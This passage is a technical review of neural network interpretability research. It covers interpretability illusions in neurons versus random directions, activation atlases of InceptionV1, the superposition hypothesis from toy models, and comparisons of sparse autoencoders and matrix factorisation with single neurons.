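The patterns were real, in that random sentences seldom had them, but they did not distinguish neurons from random directions. The samples were so small that the comparison could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

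Many of the patterns also did not hold in other texts. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to ones about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the sentences it responded to most described historical events and began with dates, and in novels they were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

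Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found them in about 56 percent of cases, while another recorded more patterns than there were sets to judge.

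They did find signs of genuine meaning when they looked beyond the top ten. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through all five bands in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7 percent of pairs would show this pattern in a single collection, and far fewer would show it in all four.

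Later researchers have automated the judging, but the problem remains. They commonly have one language model describe what a direction responds to, then test how well the description predicts the direction's activity on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained language models and for models with randomized weights. A good score can therefore reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned.

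*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the random-direction test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The paper compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which a central part stayed at or near its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of whether single directions identify known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

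These versions were only partly random. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the remaining parts, including the thresholds that decide when a direction counts as active, were still trained on the data. They also describe an experiment on a known circuit in a language model, in which frozen random directions were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the output. But on a test of precise, targeted edits to a model's behaviour, Korznikov and colleagues found that the restricted versions did as well as the trained ones, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72.

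Comparing networks with each other also avoids relying on top examples or a fixed list of concepts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 language models and 627 sentences. For each neuron in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in another, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also weakened the match with human brain activity, by about 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another.

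The original axes still fell well short of the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They also report that Khosla and colleagues found privileged axes in vision and hearing networks with the same procedure. The difference of 0.02 is hard to compare with the 80 percent drop in AlexNet because the first is a difference in average correlation in language models, while the second is a drop in the number of image classifier units that clear a fixed threshold. That number can fall sharply even if many units weaken only modestly.

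### Combinations that occur in real images

Random directions are a useful control but a poor guide to what a network represents, because most random combinations of 528 neurons may never occur. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* instead starts from combinations that occur when InceptionV1 processes photographs. Its method runs one million ImageNet images through the network and records the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. A standard algorithm arranges the vectors on a flat map, placing similar ones close together. The method then averages the vectors in each cell of a grid laid over the map and generates an image for each average, using the objective that emphasizes angle.

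The map for mixed4c has a region of animal heads, with fur and legs further down, then bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Combinations also change between layers. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate and both support the class "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single cell seems to contain both.

The atlas can also help researchers predict the network's behaviour, which is a stronger test of the atlas than whether its pictures look sensible. After studying it, the researchers could explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

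In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered the activations of another image network and used the clusters as directions. These directions scored higher for interpretability than single neurons did. However, the score measured how similar each direction's top five images were to one another, so it is open to the same illusion as any other judgement based on top images.

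An atlas depends on the photographs used to build it, so a combination that is rare in ImageNet will hardly appear. Neighbouring cells on the flat map may also be less closely related in the full activation space than they look. A common combination isn't necessarily a single feature. If sand and water often appear side by side, a cell can show their average even when the network represents them separately.

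## How superposition accounts for the mixed findings

Neurons matched human concepts much better than rotated axes did, yet some neurons respond to both cats and cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains both facts by two opposing pressures on a network. One pushes each feature, a property of the input that the network represents, to line up with a single neuron. The other pushes the network to represent more features than it has neurons, because this can improve its performance, and those features then have to share neurons.

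### Why neuron axes can be special

ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values in InceptionV1 to zero, acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons' weighted sums are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45° first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU's effect therefore depends on the axes along which it is applied.

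Elhage and colleagues use the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. Word vectors have no privileged basis, because one could multiply them all by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which would change the meaning of every axis without changing the model's behavior. The same is true of a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested were coordinates of such a stream, which may be why they did no better than random directions.

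*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the activation function causes the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, with activation functions that worked along directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 of these special directions. For each pair of special directions, Bird rotated a cone through the plane containing both and measured the share of activation vectors within about 26° of its centre. After training, the share rose as the cone neared a special direction and fell as it moved away, so the activations clustered around the special directions and not around the neuron axes.

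No activation function came before the layer that Bird measured, so the clustering must come from what the earlier weights had learned. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from very small networks, and a cluster of activations is not necessarily a concept. Bird also lists optimizers, normalization and starting weights as possible sources of special axes. One of these could explain the slight advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured for the original axes of language models.

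### More features than neurons

A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a layer uses such directions to represent more features than it has neurons. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too.

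Suppose two neurons represent three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71). The responses along four directions are as follows.

| Direction | Response to A | Response to B | Response to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Neuron 2, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 22.5° from neuron 1, (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Sum of both neurons, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

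Neuron 1 responds to both A and C, so it is polysemantic. The direction at 22.5° is worse, because it responds equally to both. A later neuron can pick out C by subtracting 0.71 from the response in the last row and applying ReLU. Its output is then 0 for A alone or B alone, and 0.29 for C.

This fails when A and B occur together. Their activations add up to (1, 1), which C would also produce at a strength of 1.41, so these two neurons alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. If each feature is independently active 1 percent of the time, C alone is 99 times as common as A and B without C, so the mistake is rare. If each is active half the time, the two cases are equally common. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are seldom active. Many visual features are probably sparse, since most positions in most photographs do not contain, for example, a dog's head.

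Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Each network had to compress a list *x* of artificial feature values into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is its transpose and *b* is a learned bias. Training reduced the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

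Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false response of 0.31 in each neighbour and −0.81 in the other two. ReLU removes the negative responses, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. Without ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Those networks had no privileged basis. In another experiment, which used ten features and five neurons, the team also applied ReLU to the compressed layer. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were active between about 20 and 50 percent of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three features in a code much like A, B and C. When they were active 5 to 8 percent of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. For each setting, the team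 trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error.

A larger network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, was trained to compute absolute values. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. This is one way a neuron's top images can make it seem to respond to a single feature when it responds to several.

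The theory also fits the finding that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Under the theory, rarer features are more likely to share neurons, and later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But researchers had already noticed this pattern, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalize to real networks.

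### Rereading the combined images

In the example, the sum of the two neurons points exactly along C. An image optimized for both neurons could therefore show C, a separate feature, or only A and B together. A viewer can't tell which from the image alone, because either raises the score. Each unit of C adds about 1.4 to the sum, while each unit of A or B adds 1, so the program may well mix all three.

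In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. To represent four colours and four shapes, a network could have 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. It could instead have four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so that a green square activates one of each, which Olah calls composition. In a third code, green is the sum of two neurons and square is the sum of two others, and each of these neurons also helps to represent other colours or shapes. Any colour can still be combined with any shape, but the colours are in superposition with one another, and so are the shapes.

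The black-and-white mosaic from 2017 looks like composition, because each neuron has a recognizable meaning and both meanings are visible in the joint image. If the joint image contained an object that appears in neither neuron's own images, that would be a reason to suspect superposition. A researcher could check by looking for photographs that activate both neurons, or for later neurons that use the sum of the two.

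Olah also points out that the two strategies compete. If features can occur in any combination, *n* neurons can represent only *n* of them without confusion, but the number can grow exponentially with *n* if only one feature occurs at a time.

However, the two-neuron example generalizes poorly to random directions in larger layers. With only two neurons, every direction between the axes is within 22.5° of A, B or C. In mixed4d, a random direction is typically about 82° from the nearest axis. Even if the layer represented 52,800 features in randomly scattered directions, the nearest feature would typically be about 79° away. Superposition therefore does little to explain why some random directions look meaningful. A better explanation is still that the top images show whichever feature contributes most.

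Interference could also distort optimized images. A program that maximizes one feature can raise the score by adding traces of many others that overlap with it slightly. Adversarial examples may exploit the same overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their small networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled. They hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to this vulnerability in practice.

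### From the cat and car neuron to the theory

*Zoom In* is the documented link between the 2017 article and this theory. In that essay, Olah and colleagues credited *Feature Visualization* with the earlier discussion of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and asked why such neurons form. These neurons concerned them partly because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

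Olah and colleagues' main evidence came from the weights of InceptionV1. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and there is no comparable car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

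This example matters because it comes from a real network that had already isolated cars before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing cannot simply be a failure to tell the two apart. But one circuit doesn't show that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. The toy models of 2022 were an attempt to test that part of the idea under controlled conditions.

Chris Olah co-wrote all three works. Elhage and colleagues trace the superposition hypothesis to the existence of polysemantic neurons, which the 2017 article illustrated. Using the hypothesis to explain that article's joint images and random directions is an interpretation made in hindsight.

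### Looking for better directions

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this by approximating each activation vector *h* as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

The *d*s are learned directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and the *f*s are their strengths, which are zero or positive. In a common version, training penalizes both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, so that only a few directions are active at once.

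An autoencoder that has learned A, B and C can represent the activations (0.71, 0.71) as C at strength 1 or as A and B at 0.71 each. The total strength is 1 for the first option and 1.42 for the second, so the penalty favours C. It also favours C for (1, 1), with 1.41 against 2, even if A and B are really both present. Using the penalty to resolve the ambiguity amounts to assuming that fewer active features are more likely. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may even learn a direction for C when the network has no such feature.

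In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared learned directions with neurons in experiments with human participants. They took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on the 300 images that excited the neuron most, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations from directions without negative entries, rather than with a sparse autoencoder. They chose this method because ReLU leaves no negative activations.

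Participants took the common two-choice image test, with nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images for reference. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard task | 78.8 percent | 83.5 percent |
| ResNet50, contrast images from similar categories | 76.2 percent | 85.1 percent |
| VGG16, contrast images from similar categories | 77.1 percent | 81.5 percent |

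Colin and colleagues used similar categories to stop participants from answering by elimination. The advantage of learned directions in ResNet50 grew with this control, though they judged that the control only partly solved the problem. The result agrees with that of Klindt and colleagues, who found an advantage for clusters using an automated score rather than human judgement. It still relies on top images, and the method may favour the learned directions because each one captures the most common pattern among a neuron's top images. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, for example, a learned direction could capture the cats and leave out the cars.

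With only ten directions per neuron, the experiment also cannot show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Colin and colleagues approached that question by measuring how closely each learned direction *d* follows a single axis. In a layer with *p* neurons, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. With four neurons, a direction along one axis scores 1, an equal mixture of two neurons about 0.59 and an equal mixture of all four 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which the 2024 paper, in its revised form, takes to mean that ResNet50 has more superposition. In their 2026 journal abstract, Colin and colleagues say only that ResNet50's representations are potentially more superposed. The caution is justified because features can be spread over many neurons without outnumbering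 them, as they would be after a simple rotation of the axes.

The same distinction matters for *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Dey and colleagues compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components, which are directions at right angles chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-variance components one after another than when they did the same with neurons. This is partly expected, because the top components contain at least as much variation as the same number of neurons. They also found the components significantly more interpretable than the neurons. But a layer cannot have more principal components than neurons, so the components cannot be a complete list of the layer's features if superposition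 is widespread.

An earlier experiment suggests that requiring feature directions to be at right angles to each other can hide features. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, orientation and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Principal component analysis, which requires right angles, recovered frequency and phase but not orientation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require them, recovered all three. Non-negative matrix factorization, the method Colin and colleagues later used, recovered none.

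In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent components showed all seven properties that the researchers expected from earlier studies of single neurons. Principal components lacked two of these properties in the first layer and one in the second. To interpret a direction, the researchers optimized a series of images for points along it, a method similar to the interpolation between two neurons in the 2017 article. The researchers warned that people are more likely to notice changes they expect.

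Sparse autoencoders are also hard to judge by how interpretable their directions seem. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random versions that scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. People may find a learned direction clearer than a neuron even if the network does not use it as a unit. To address this, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the classifiers' outputs were to each direction. Learned directions mattered about as much as the matched neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. They therefore affect the networks' decisions, but this doesn't show that they are the networks' own features.

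### Features that may not be directions

Some properties do not fit a single direction well. InceptionV1 has families of neurons that detect the same curve at different orientations. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew, so the activations move along a path through activation space as the curve turns. A list of directions can include each orientation but would not show that they are all values of one variable. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the view that features can have several dimensions, but their intuition is that networks will mostly use linear representations because other kinds are less efficient.

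Relationships between features are another difficulty. If a layer only adds directions for red, blue, square and circle, the sum is the same for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. A convolutional network can keep the objects apart by position, but other networks need some way to record which properties belong together. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors can overlook this information. Some mechanisms may use vectors that link pieces of information, like labels, but have no meaning of their own. A researcher trying to interpret such a vector from its top examples might find no pattern, or a false one.

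There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider calling any understandable property a feature, but this would exclude properties that people don't yet understand. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition also makes the theory hard to test on InceptionV1, because nobody has a list of the features that would get their own neurons in a larger version. By this definition, polysemantic neurons result from limited network size, and single neurons would still be the right units in a large enough network.
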